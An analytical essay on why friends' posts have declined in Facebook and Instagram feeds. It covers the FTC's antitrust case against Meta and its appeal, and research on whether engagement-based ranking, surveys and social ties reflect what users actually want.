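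Friends' posts meanwhile became less interesting because users' lists of friends went out of date. A person who joined Facebook at university may still be connected to someone from a summer camp and someone from a party, but not to the people they now have lunch with. In 2022, a Meta executive wrote in an email thread with other executives that "a lot of people's friend graphs are stale". This fits Wei's observation that people add connections much more readily than they remove them.

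TikTok was the fifth cause, and the evidence for it is fairly strong. People were moving time from Meta's apps to TikTok before Meta launched Reels, and TikTok's arrival slowed the growth of time spent on every part of Facebook and Instagram, including the parts that showed friends' posts. Reels also carried fewer ads than the older feeds and reduced Meta's revenue in the short term, a loss Meta would have had little reason to accept without competition.

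The last cause was that people became less willing to post where hundreds of others could see, and more inclined to send things to one friend or a small group. If Ana's cousin sends holiday photos to a group chat instead of posting them, the feed can't show them to Ana. Of the people who use Facebook on a given day, about 5% post something of their own in the main feed. Mosseri put Instagram's rate at "maybe 1 in 40 or 30".

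Meta's staff attributed friends' shrinking share of the feed to a shortage of posts. In an internal Instagram presentation, they warned that "we are running out" of posts from friends and family to show, and judged that the ranking algorithm was unlikely to be the reason for the decline. In a Facebook presentation, staff called it "almost impossible" to increase the number of friends' posts, given the fall in public posting. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought the case, had argued that Meta neglected friends' content because it faced no competition for it. The court rejected this argument and held that friends' posts had become scarcer largely because friends post less.

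### Whether feeds discourage posting

Meta may also have helped cause the shortage of friends' posts. If Facebook fills Ana's feed with strangers' videos, fewer people see what her friends post. A friend who used to get thirty likes and now gets three may stop posting, which leaves Facebook with fewer friends' posts and more space to fill. Ranking could therefore contribute to the shortage even if it never hid a post that Ana was eager to see.

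The Instagram presentation doesn't rule this out. It addressed whether ranking was reducing friends' share of the feed, given the posts available, but the number of posts available may depend on how many people saw earlier ones.

The court's own account contains such a loop. It wrote that the other five changes, including TikTok's rise and Meta's response with Reels, "both caused and were reinforced by" the new reluctance to post in public. When the court later addressed the FTC's accusation, it attributed the reluctance to the friends themselves, relying on testimony and the two internal presentations.

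The available evidence on timing mostly favours the court. By 2018, Facebook users were sending 63 messages for every post they made, and people who wanted to share a picture with friends mostly did so privately. Instagram launched Reels two years later, so recommended video cannot have started the retreat from public posting, though it could have sped it up. Ranking is also much older than Reels, so some posts reached few people well before strangers' videos arrived.

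About 1 in 6 or 7 Instagram users posts a Story on a given day, at least four times the rate for posts in the main feed. Many people are evidently still willing to share with a fairly wide circle if the post disappears after a day and sits apart from the main feed. Either feature could explain the difference. But Facebook users post Stories at about the same low rate as ordinary posts, so a separate space is not enough by itself.

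A more direct test would compare the number of friends' posts with the views each one gets. If friends post less but Facebook gives their posts the same amount of space, each post should reach more people. If Facebook also cuts that space, each post's reach depends on which falls faster. Friends' share of feed views fell by about 60% between the end of 2021 and the second quarter of 2026, from 51.1% to 20.2%. If total feed views stayed the same, the average friend's post got fewer views unless friends' posting also fell by at least 60%. The category change makes the 60% figure too high, perhaps by a lot. Meta's quarterly reports give shares of views rather than views per post, but Meta could make the comparison from its own records.

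Even a fall in views per post would not prove that smaller audiences discourage people from posting. To test that, Meta would have to show some randomly chosen users' posts to more of their friends and count how often those users post over the following months.

Facebook has run an experiment that sounds similar, raising or lowering the amount of friends' content in some users' feeds by 20%, but the court reported only the effect on how much time those users spent on Facebook. Even if Facebook had counted posts, this design could hardly have detected whether people post less when fewer friends see their posts. Suppose 1% of users see 20% fewer posts from friends. About three of Ana's cousin's 300 friends would be in the test, and her audience would shrink by around 0.2%. She would never notice, so she would have no reason to post less.

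The fall in public posting is therefore a good explanation for why Facebook and Instagram have fewer friends' posts to show, but a weaker one for why the feeds changed at all. Group chats would probably have drawn people away from public posting under any feed design. It is not known how many more people would still post if their friends reliably saw their posts.

### The appeal

The FTC announced on 20 January 2026 that it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). In its opening brief in May, the FTC argued that it only had to prove that Meta had a monopoly when it sued in 2020, and that TikTok's later growth therefore did not matter. It also argued that TikTok "does not meaningfully serve the demand for friends-and-family sharing", according to MediaPost's *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against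 Meta* (2026).

The second argument is that friends' posts can take up a small percentage of people's time and still meet a need that strangers' videos don't. In the lower court, the FTC compared Meta to a town's only supermarket, which starts selling pet food and so competes with pet shops, but is still the only place to buy groceries. The court answered that users had switched from friends' posts to TikTok, so the two competed even though they were different. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which supports the FTC's appeal, objects that the court gave decisive weight to Meta's experiments on how people move their time between apps.

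Meta replied in August that friends' content had become a small fraction of both feeds "by any accounting". For Facebook it cited the figure of under 15%, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), not the 25% in its other document. The appeals court could reverse the judgment on the question of timing without changing any of these figures.

The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument by 27 August, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta. The FTC was still trying to revive the case on 6 October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

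## What a chosen tie tells a ranking system that viewing behaviour does not

Watching a video for 25 seconds and accepting a friend request are different kinds of evidence about what a person wants. Ana makes hundreds of small viewing choices in an evening, mostly without thinking about them, whereas she chose to befriend her cousin once, years ago, and has left the friendship in place since.

### What a friendship records

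Adding someone as a friend is a standing request to hear from them. Ana added her cousin before she knew what her cousin would post, so her request covers the dull posts as well as the striking ones, and it lasts until she withdraws it.

The friendship also explains why some posts matter to Ana. A model that compares pictures would rate her cousin's baby photo as nearly identical to millions of others, but Ana cares about it because of whose baby it is. Strangers' reactions to the photo would never reveal that.

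When the cousin reshares an article about a school closure, she is judging that people who know her should see it. If Ana has never read anything about schools, her own viewing history gives a model no basis for recommending the article.

Every user supplies watch time for every post they see, including the many users who never like or comment, and it reflects what they are doing today. But Ana may watch 25 seconds of an argument in a car park because she is interested, because she is bored, or because she finds it hard to look away.

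Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these cases in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* They followed 17 Android users for a week, captured their screens every five seconds, and asked them each evening which sessions they regretted. A language model sorted 34,313 screenshots by activity. Within social media apps, participants were most likely to regret looking at comments and recommended posts. When they opened an app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else over 60% of the time. Seventeen people are too few to give reliable rates, but earlier research is consistent with these results. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) summarises it as showing that people rarely regret messaging and posting but often regret scrolling through feeds and recommendations.

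### When longer sessions leave users worse off

A well-intentioned platform can still misread watch time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest loves them, and refills the bowl. The guest was hoping that somebody would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

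They model a user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app, but can close it only when the impulsive self has lost interest. They count the deliberate self's gains and losses as the user's welfare.

Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of a post to the deliberate self while she still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time a post takes.
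- q is the probability, after each post, that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to her.
- p is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness".

On average she sees 1/(1 − q) posts that she wants, followed by p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. She gains v − W from each wanted post and loses W on each unwanted one, which gives:

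Expected posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected welfare per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that for Ana v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. She wants ten posts on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its posts more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Chance that a post hooks her (p) | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Total posts | Welfare |
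|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | She stops opening the app | – | 0 | 0 |

A platform that tested all six versions and kept the one with the longest visits would choose the fifth, in which Ana gets nothing from her visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness changes. As moreishness increases, engagement climbs steadily until the user abruptly quits.

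Now suppose the platform finds better posts, so that Ana wants 13 of them instead of 10 and none of them hooks her. Her visit is 13 posts long, as in the third row, but her welfare is 6.5 instead of 2. The platform can't tell these two cases apart by measuring the average length of a visit, because it is the same in both.

Posts that make Ana want more aren't always bad for her. If they are also more valuable, say with v rising by 0.4 times p, her welfare rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 4.2 when p reaches 0.8. More engagement can therefore accompany either higher or lower welfare, depending on p.

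The model does not distinguish friends from strangers, and a cousin's posts about a quarrel with her landlord can be as hard to stop looking at as a video of an axe. The model is relevant to ties because what a choice reveals about someone's welfare depends on which self made it. If accepting a friend request is usually the deliberate self's decision, then Ana's list of friends contains information about her welfare that the length of her visits does not.

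### Quick choices and slow ones

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked 300 American Facebook users how they consider potential friends and how they scroll through posts. The users reported deliberating more about friends on all nine measures, which included how much care and mental effort they put in. The gap ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations, so it was not always large.

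The researchers then looked at whether learning from quick choices does harm. Snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones, so an algorithm that learns from them should favour people of the user's own group more than the user would wish. The researchers compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranked friends' posts and learned from scrolling, while People You May Know ranked potential friends and learned from friending.

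In the American audit, 662 users shared their screens over Zoom and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to see each post from a person among the first 60 items in their News Feed. Interviewers noted each poster's apparent race, and the users did not know that race was the subject. Among posts that users wanted equally, those from people of their own race ranked 1.19 places higher. The researchers also recorded the first 60 friend suggestions for 436 of these users and found no detectable bias. The data ruled out an own-race advantage of more than 0.19 places.

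An audit of 200 users in India compared Hindus and Muslims and found that posts from a user's own religious group ranked 1.11 places higher in the News Feed. The estimated difference for friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, but with so few users the true figure could have been as high as 0.84.

The gap between what users want to see and what they react to is clearer in a smaller American sample of 104 users. Both the feed and users' quick reactions were more biased towards people of the user's own race than users' stated preferences were. Such people had written 44.7% of the ten posts each user most wanted to see, 50.5% of the ten that Facebook put first, and 59.9% of the last ten the user had liked, commented on or otherwise reacted to.

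All the News Feed comparisons were between people the user had already befriended. A white user had deliberately added a Black friend, and the ranking then pushed that friend's posts down based on quicker behaviour. A friend-based feed that ranks posts by engagement can therefore waste the information in a friendship, and Facebook's was doing so long before strangers' videos came to dominate the feed.

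The comparison is imperfect because the two algorithms differ in many ways besides the speed of the choices behind them, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers also measured different things, asking users how much they wanted to see a post but how familiar they were with a suggested friend. If most of the people a user knows are of the same race, suggestions that are unbiased at each level of familiarity can still be mostly people of that race.

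A laboratory experiment better isolated the effect of speed. The researchers attached randomly chosen names to film recommendations and asked 981 people to pick four films. Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender's name suggested someone from the participant's own group, and those with a fast countdown on the screen were 3.1 points more likely. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices ranked such films 2.7 places higher, while one trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

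A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no statistically significant favouritism in either rushed or unhurried choices. The algorithms trained on those choices still favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 places when trained on rushed choices and 1.9 when trained on unhurried ones. The researchers attribute this to algorithms magnifying small biases, but each algorithm learned from a single set of choices, so chance may also have played a part. Together, the studies make it likely that slower choices are better evidence of what people want, but they don't show how much better.

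Platforms record other slow choices besides friending. Writing a comment usually takes more thought than letting a video play, and a ranking formula can give comments more weight. Agan and her co-authors also suggest asking a small sample of users what they want, comparing their answers with their clicks, and using the differences to correct everyone's rankings. If that worked well enough, a platform could recover much of what it lost when it began relying less on ties.

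### Asking users what they want

Meta has built something similar for Facebook Reels, a small model called the User True Interest Survey (UTIS), which it described in January 2026. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, Facebook asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. Thousands of people answer each day, but they are a tiny fraction of Facebook's users, so Meta trains UTIS to predict how other users would answer. Its inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of behaviour such as likes and viewing.

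The surveys first showed that the rules of thumb Meta had been using to infer interests from behaviour were poor. Their precision was 48.3%, so when they marked a video as matching someone's interests, the person disagreed more than half the time.

| Measure | What it means | Old heuristics | UTIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of videos marked as a match that users agreed were a match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
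| Recall | Share of the videos users called a match that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | Share of all judgements that were correct | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Precision improved about two-thirds as much as Social Media Today reported. It gave a rise from 48.3% to "more than 70%", apparently by comparing the old precision with the new accuracy. More than a third of the videos UTIS marks as a match are still mismatches.

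Facebook now modestly boosts videos with a high UTIS score and demotes those with a low one. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Satisfaction and engagement rose together, as they do in the favourable part of the two-selves model. A change that pleased users but shortened their visits would test Meta's priorities more.

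Other short-video services also have plenty of data on behaviour but few questionnaire answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats those answers as a small but high-quality sample of what users value, and uses them to guide a ranking system that learns mostly from clicks, viewing, likes and skips.

A survey's results depend on its question, and a question about interests leaves out relationships. Ana might honestly rate her cousin's recording of a school play one out of five for matching her interests and still not want to miss it.

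A company also has to choose which answers to act on. *Retentive Relevance*, a study by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three survey questions by how well they predicted whether a user would come back the next day. Using other data, such as recent activity, a model predicted this correctly 78.0% of the time. Asking users how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen, and adding their answers to the model, raised the figure to 83.0%. Asking whether the video matched their interests gave 78.2%, and asking whether it had been worth their time gave 78.0%, neither a statistically significant improvement.

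The researchers added the question about returning to a large platform's ranking system for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%, so users benefited at least a little. But the study judged survey questions by how well they predicted return visits, and by that standard, knowing whether a video was worth someone's time is useless.

Return visits are still better evidence than long visits if the two-selves model is right, because the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. This reasoning fails if Ana opens it out of habit while waiting for a kettle to boil. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that results over one day or two weeks don't establish lasting value to users.

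Their study does support the case for asking users. Any engagement signal, such as what someone had clicked or watched, revealed very little about how they answered the question about returning. The researchers note that part of this gap may reflect the difference between answering a question and using an app. Even so, it is hard to argue that behaviour already contains everything users could say.

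### Friend Bubbles

Meta has also been putting social ties back into recommended video with Friend Bubbles, a feature that marks Reels a user's friends have liked or reacted to. If Ana's cousin reacts to the axe video with a laugh, Facebook can show Ana the video with a bubble for her cousin, and Ana can tap the bubble to start a chat.

Facebook first uses two models to work out which friends matter to Ana, according to an engineering account that Meta published in March 2026. One learns from a survey that asks randomly chosen users whether they feel close to a particular Facebook friend in real life. It relates the answers to information such as mutual friends, how the two people interact, where they are and how much they post. Every week it estimates closeness for trillions of pairs of friends. The other learns from what people do when they see a bubble, including whether they like, comment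 on or reshare the video.

The engineers found that videos friends had reacted to often ranked low, but not because of poor quality. The ranking models had no information about how close the viewer was to the friend. They scored the axe video using signals that predict interest in any video, which don't capture the value that comes from the relationship. Some of these videos were never ranked because retrieval hadn't selected them.

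Meta therefore made retrieval search for videos that close friends had reacted to, and gave the ranking models information about closeness. It also added a new term to the ranking formula:

P(video engagement | bubble impression)

The new term is the probability that Ana will engage with the video, given that she has seen a friend's bubble on it. Suppose Facebook's models predict a 10% chance that she would engage with the axe video on its own, and a 15% chance once she sees that her cousin laughed at it. With the new term, the video's score can reflect the 15% chance. Meta says the new objective is meant "to maximize overall video engagement", with adjustable weights to balance social interaction against it.

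Meta reports the results without figures. In surveys, users gave videos with bubbles higher interest scores and responded to them more positively. People who saw bubbles spent more time watching and interacting, mostly in longer sessions, and the improvement came primarily from "deeper video consumption". The survey answers are decent evidence that people like the feature. The longer sessions are much weaker evidence, because in the two-selves model they can mean either that Ana found more to enjoy or that she found it harder to stop.

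It is also unclear how much effect the bubbles themselves have. Friends tend to have similar tastes, so Ana might have liked the axe video just as much without knowing that her cousin had laughed at it. *Social Influence in Social Advertising* (Bakshy, Eckles and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments that Facebook ran in 2011, which randomly varied whether an ad mentioned, in light grey text, a friend who liked the advertised page. Naming the friend increased clicks and new likes for the page, especially when the two people communicated a lot. Even when the ad named nobody, people were more likely to respond if their close friends liked the page.

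A friendship therefore helps a feed in two ways. It predicts Ana's tastes, which a model with enough data on her viewing might predict without knowing who her friends are. It also changes how she responds to a post when she knows a friend is involved, an effect that disappears if the feed shows her the same video without mentioning her cousin. The ads experiment measured clicks, so it can't establish whether people welcomed the influence.

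The same research is a reason for caution about another Meta finding, that videos with more bubbles get more engagement. When Bakshy and colleagues randomly varied whether an ad named one, two or three friends, the effect of each extra name differed substantially from estimates from ordinary usage data. A video that four of Ana's friends liked may do well simply because it is a good video.

Friend Bubbles only partly restores the old arrangement. A reshare would show that the cousin chose to pass the video on, but her laugh shows only that she found it funny. Facebook's models, rather than anyone in Ana's family, determine whether Ana sees it, and they use her tie to her cousin to predict whether she will engage.

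### Friendship as an input to a language model

*ConnectionMind* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach further. Its system, which Meta has deployed for short videos, gives a language model a map of the people, groups, pages and videos around a user. The model follows connections until it reaches a video to recommend. A path might run from Ana to her cousin to a video the cousin watched, or from Ana to her building's group to a video someone shared there.

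The full model takes a lot of computing power to run, so Meta uses it directly only for the most active 5–10% of users. A smaller model that imitates its paths serves everyone else. In a test on tens of millions of users, the system increased watch time by 0.43% and video sessions by 0.22%.

In tests on past data, the system found 88% more of the videos that users went on to engage with than Meta's existing model did. A language model almost nine times as large, working without the map, found 39% more. This suggests that connections contain information a model can't get from understanding videos better, though the larger model's lack of special training for the task may explain some of the gap. The tests don't show how much of that information comes from friendships, because the map also links videos that the same people watched and users who behave alike.

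Han and colleagues attribute part of the gain in watch time to greater trust, reasoning that the recommendations have a social basis. But they measured viewing, and people can watch a lot of video they don't trust.

### How good a signal is a friendship?

Many Facebook friendships are poor evidence of what someone wants to see. Ana's friend list is partly out of date, for the reasons Meta's own executives gave, and it includes people she accepted out of politeness. A colleague's friend request is awkward to refuse, and Ana may have accepted it deliberately, to avoid offending him, without wanting to see his holiday photos.

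Some of these ties also began as a model's suggestions. If People You May Know shows Ana an old classmate because they have twelve friends in common, and she accepts the suggestion, the new friendship partly reflects the software's earlier prediction. A platform that then treats the friendship as independent evidence of what she wants is partly counting its own prediction as her choice.

Meta's recent work suggests that the useful ties are few but dependable. Han and her co-authors report from Meta's usage logs that what a user watches overlaps mainly with a small number of friends, pages and groups, which tend to stay the same over time, though they give no numbers. The closeness survey behind Friend Bubbles deals with outdated and polite friendships more directly, since people say how they feel about each other now. Both methods make the signal more accurate by having a model estimate which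 of Ana's friends count, so the signal used for ranking is no longer entirely her own choice.

An experiment on the Chinese app WeChat casts doubt on how useful friends' judgement is to readers. In *Algorithms vs. Peers*, Huang, Ji and Lin (2025) randomly assigned 2.1 million users to one of three versions of a channel that recommends articles. In one version, an algorithm picked the articles. The other two showed articles that the user's contacts had shared, one with the contacts' endorsements visible and the other with them hidden. The researchers called an article novel if the user hadn't clicked on its topic in the previous month.

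Articles shared by friends were about 1.3% more likely than the algorithm's to cover a subject unfamiliar to the reader. But among the articles people opened, novelty was 2.8% higher with the algorithm than with friends' articles whose endorsements were hidden. Showing the endorsements raised novelty among the opened articles by only 0.7%. The algorithm was better at finding unfamiliar subjects that people would try.

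These differences are small, but the comparison probably understates them because WeChat filled the friends' versions with the algorithm's picks whenever shared articles ran out. An article about school closures doesn't help Ana if she never opens it, so the result counts against relying on friends to broaden what people read. But Huang and colleagues measured success by clicks, which are often quick choices themselves. It would be better to also ask readers, some days later, which articles they were glad to have read.

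## Whether users wanted the friends' posts they no longer see

Facebook showed some users 20% more friends' content in their feeds and others 20% less. Time spent on Facebook barely changed in either group. If friends normally supplied 25 of every 100 posts in Ana's feed, she would have seen 30 or 20 during the test.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia used this result against the FTC, which had pointed out that users kept telling Meta they wanted more from their friends. The court gave more weight to what users did than to what they said, and several larger changes in behaviour supported its view.

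### Instagram with and without Reels

When Instagram introduced Reels, it withheld the feature from a group of users, called a holdout, to measure its effect. Users with Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram than the holdout, opened the app over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Mosseri testified that in his 17 years at the company, no other set of features had done so well in a holdout test. A similar test on Facebook had similar results.

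More frequent visits alone would have raised total time by only about 10%, so most of the increase came from visits lasting around a third longer. The two-selves model suggests that longer visits are weaker evidence of value than people's decisions to open the app or keep using it. Reels also led people to open the app more often and keep using it, but these effects were far smaller.

The holdout compared Instagram with and without Reels, but didn't test giving the same space to friends' posts or strangers' posts. People with Reels spent less time in the main feed and marginally less on Stories, so Reels took some time from the places where friends' posts appear. But total time rose by almost half, so much of the time people spent on Reels was additional time on Instagram, and Ana could want both Reels and her cousin's photos.

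Before Meta had Reels, young American adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok spread among them. In 2021, Meta estimated that TikTok caused the Facebook users who had adopted it to spend 17–26% less time on Facebook. These people had downloaded another company's app to watch strangers' videos, without Meta putting such videos in front of them. This is the best evidence from the trial that many people preferred strangers' videos to at least some of their friends' posts.

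### When an app disappears

The court also looked at what people did when they suddenly lost an app.

| Event | Length | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube outage, 2018 | 90 minutes | Time on Facebook rose 7%. |
| TikTok ban in India, from 2020 | Nine months of data | Time on Facebook rose by over 60% and time on Instagram by 150%. |
| Outage of Meta's apps, October 2021 | Several hours | TikTok gained the most use, followed by YouTube. |
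| TikTok shutdown in the United States, January 2025 | About half a day | Instagram use rose 58% or 72%, depending on the measurement, and Facebook use rose 10% or 12%. |

Meta's outage is the most relevant to friends' posts. Reels was still new, so the court reasoned that people were looking to replace their friends' posts rather than strangers' videos. They still turned first to TikTok. Snapchat, which the FTC considers one of Meta's few real competitors, gained less than a third as much use as TikTok.

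But an outage of a few hours only delays friends' posts. Ana could look at her cousin's baby photo when Facebook came back, and until then she needed something else to do. If her cousin had posted the photo only on Facebook, no other app could have shown it to her. Choosing TikTok would show how she prefers to spend a free half-hour when Facebook is down, but not how much she would mind never seeing the photo.

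India's ban lasted long enough to avoid this problem. Meta's expert witness, John List, compared India with an average of other countries, weighted so that their use of Meta's apps matched India's before the ban. Nine months later, time on Facebook was flat in the comparison group and time on Instagram had risen by about 25%. The ban therefore seems to have raised time on Facebook by around 60% and doubled it on Instagram.

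These people moved the other way, from TikTok to Facebook, which did not add Reels until 2021. Both events show only that each app can fill much of the time the other leaves free. If switching apps proved a preference, the move to TikTok during an outage would mean that people liked strangers' videos better, and the move to Facebook after a ban would mean that they liked Facebook's older mix better.

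That was enough for the court, which had to decide whether the apps compete. It compared friends' photos and strangers' videos to Chinese and Mexican restaurants. The comparison also shows the limits of the evidence, because if every Chinese restaurant in a town closed, the Mexican restaurants would fill up even though many people would still miss Chinese food.

### What an hour on Facebook is worth

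List also ran an experiment that the court considered the best single piece of evidence on what people see as alternatives to Meta's apps. He recruited 6,000 people and tracked their phone use for four weeks. For the next four weeks, he paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and paid the others a fixed weekly amount. Those paid for each hour they cut reduced their time on the app by about two-thirds.

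To find the closest substitutes for Facebook, List divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of people's phone time before the payments began. If an app took up 10% of someone's phone time and then received 20% of the time freed from Facebook, its ratio would be 2. A ratio of 1 would mean the app gained only as much of the freed time as people's earlier habits would predict.

| App people used instead | Ratio when cutting Facebook | Ratio when cutting Instagram |
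|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Instagram was the closest substitute for Facebook and no other app stood out, so there is little sign that people replaced Facebook mainly by messaging their friends. Many people also have friends on Instagram, though.

People gave up most of their time on these apps when paid $4 an hour, so they probably valued most of those hours at less than $4 above whatever they did instead. People can therefore spend much of their day on an app even if they would lose little by doing something else. It would be useful to know what people saw in the third of their time that they kept, and whether they gave up strangers' videos before news from friends.

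### Why time can be a poor measure of preference

Advertising is a good test of how well time spent reflects what people like. Meta's internal documents consistently treat ads as something users dislike, and the top two complaints in one Instagram survey were about seeing too many ads. Yet when Facebook shows a small group of users no ads, they spend only 7% more time on the platform.

The court concluded that people dislike ads only slightly, noting that fewer than 0.01% of users had taken up Meta's offer of a paid version without ads in Europe. That may be right, but the time people spend on a feed may also depend only weakly on how much they like it, especially if they open it out of habit. If removing every ad adds only 7% to that time, then a fifth more posts from friends could please people noticeably without keeping them on Facebook any longer.

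The friend-content experiment has another weakness, which follows from the court's reasoning. The court argued that Meta had no reason to suppress friends' posts because it tunes its algorithms to maximise the time people spend. If Meta had already found roughly the best mix for that purpose, a small change in either direction would barely affect time spent, however much people would miss their friends' posts if they lost them all.

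Suppose Ana spends 40 minutes a day on Facebook when friends supply 25% of her feed, and that this is the share that keeps her there longest. In this invented example, her time falls with the square of the distance from that share:

Minutes = 40 − 0.01 × (friends' share − 25)²

At a share of 20% or 30%, she spends 39.75 minutes, a change of less than 1%. With no friends' posts, she spends 33.75 minutes, a drop of 16%. An experiment that tested only shares of 20% and 30% would show almost no effect and miss the much larger loss from removing friends' posts entirely.

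The extra posts were also unlikely to be the ones Ana cared about most. A ranked feed already puts the highest-scoring friends' posts near the top, so 20% more would mostly add posts that Facebook had judged less interesting. The court wrote that "marginal posts from marginal friends" are not what draws people to Meta's apps. The experiment reasonably supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that people would hardly notice losing posts from their closest friends.

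The Reels holdout and the arrival of TikTok were both large changes, so the objection about size doesn't apply to them. But all of these results rely on time spent, which the court called "an imperfect yardstick" when it calculated market shares, because watching a video takes longer than scrolling past a picture. Ana might need three seconds to learn that an old friend's father has died, and then call the friend that evening. The call doesn't count as time on Facebook, and the three seconds count for less than watching a video about restoring an axe.

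The court also found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years ago to today's versions. It is probably right, but the old apps also lacked many features unrelated to whose posts fill the feed. The court left open whether today's apps would be even better if Meta faced more competition.

### What people say about friends' posts

The surveys in which users asked for more from their friends also have problems. A question about "friends" may make Ana think of the five people she loves most, but her feed would draw on everyone she has ever befriended. She can also say she wants more without giving anything up.

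Other surveys at the trial had mixed results. In one, more people said they used Instagram for entertainment than to keep up with friends and family. In another, people rated interacting with friends, family and others they knew as more important on TikTok than on Instagram. The court accepted that the surveys together suggested Americans thought of Facebook and Snapchat as more social than TikTok, but it considered the difference one of degree.

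Meta has also surveyed people for years about their satisfaction with its apps, and the scores have fallen. The FTC presented the decline as evidence that the apps had got worse. But Meta's head of survey research testified that the scores mostly measure the company's reputation, and they move with the news. For example, they rose when Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth. They are therefore poor evidence of whether users wanted friends' posts.

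### Asking about one tweet at a time

Asking people about specific posts avoids some of these problems. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, then showed participants both sets in random order and asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

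A "yes" scored 1, "indifferent" scored 0 and "no" scored −1. In an earlier version of the paper, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) gave the average ratings:

| Tweets | Chronological feed | Engagement-ranked feed | Estimated effect of ranking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.507 | 0.526 | +0.06 |
| Political | 0.519 | 0.465 | −0.18 |

People liked Twitter's choices very slightly more overall, but liked its political choices less. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer than the chronological one. Together, these results are direct evidence against treating extra time as proof that people preferred what they were shown.

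Tweets in the ranked feed also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. They left readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, though also slightly happier. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading them and a little better about their own.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest, out of roughly twenty collected. This feed contained less anger and less partisanship than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by people on the other side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. This reversed the pattern in the audit of race on Facebook, where asking people what they wanted had reduced their own group's advantage, and it suggests that people favour their own political side partly on purpose.

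In another version, the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. But the researchers had only about twenty tweets to choose from, so they could not test what a platform might find for people in a much larger pool.

These results only modestly support the idea that users lost something when feeds added strangers' posts. The ranked feed mixed recommended tweets with tweets from followed accounts, and on average 2.35 of its ten tweets also appeared in the chronological feed. The comparison therefore combines the effect of ranking with the effect of adding strangers. A chronological feed is also a weak baseline, since it shows the newest tweets rather than the best. A well-ranked feed drawn only from followed accounts might have done better than both.

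Participants often followed accounts that did not belong to friends. Only 53 of the 806 participants said they used Twitter mainly to stay connected to other people. Most used it for entertainment or to stay informed, so the study provides little evidence about whether users wanted to see personal posts from friends and family.

### Choosing accounts and reacting to posts

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined which posts X's ranking favoured among those from accounts people already followed. This separates the effect of ranking from the effect of adding strangers' posts. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to estimate how strongly each post expressed 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature, and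 compared these estimates with the values participants said they held.

They measured the match with a correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The values in posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' own, while the values the ranking favoured had an average correlation of −0.15. People had chosen accounts that reflected their values fairly well, but X's ranking tended to favour posts that didn't.

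The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. When the researchers repeated the study, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive, so the finding is less certain for Republicans.

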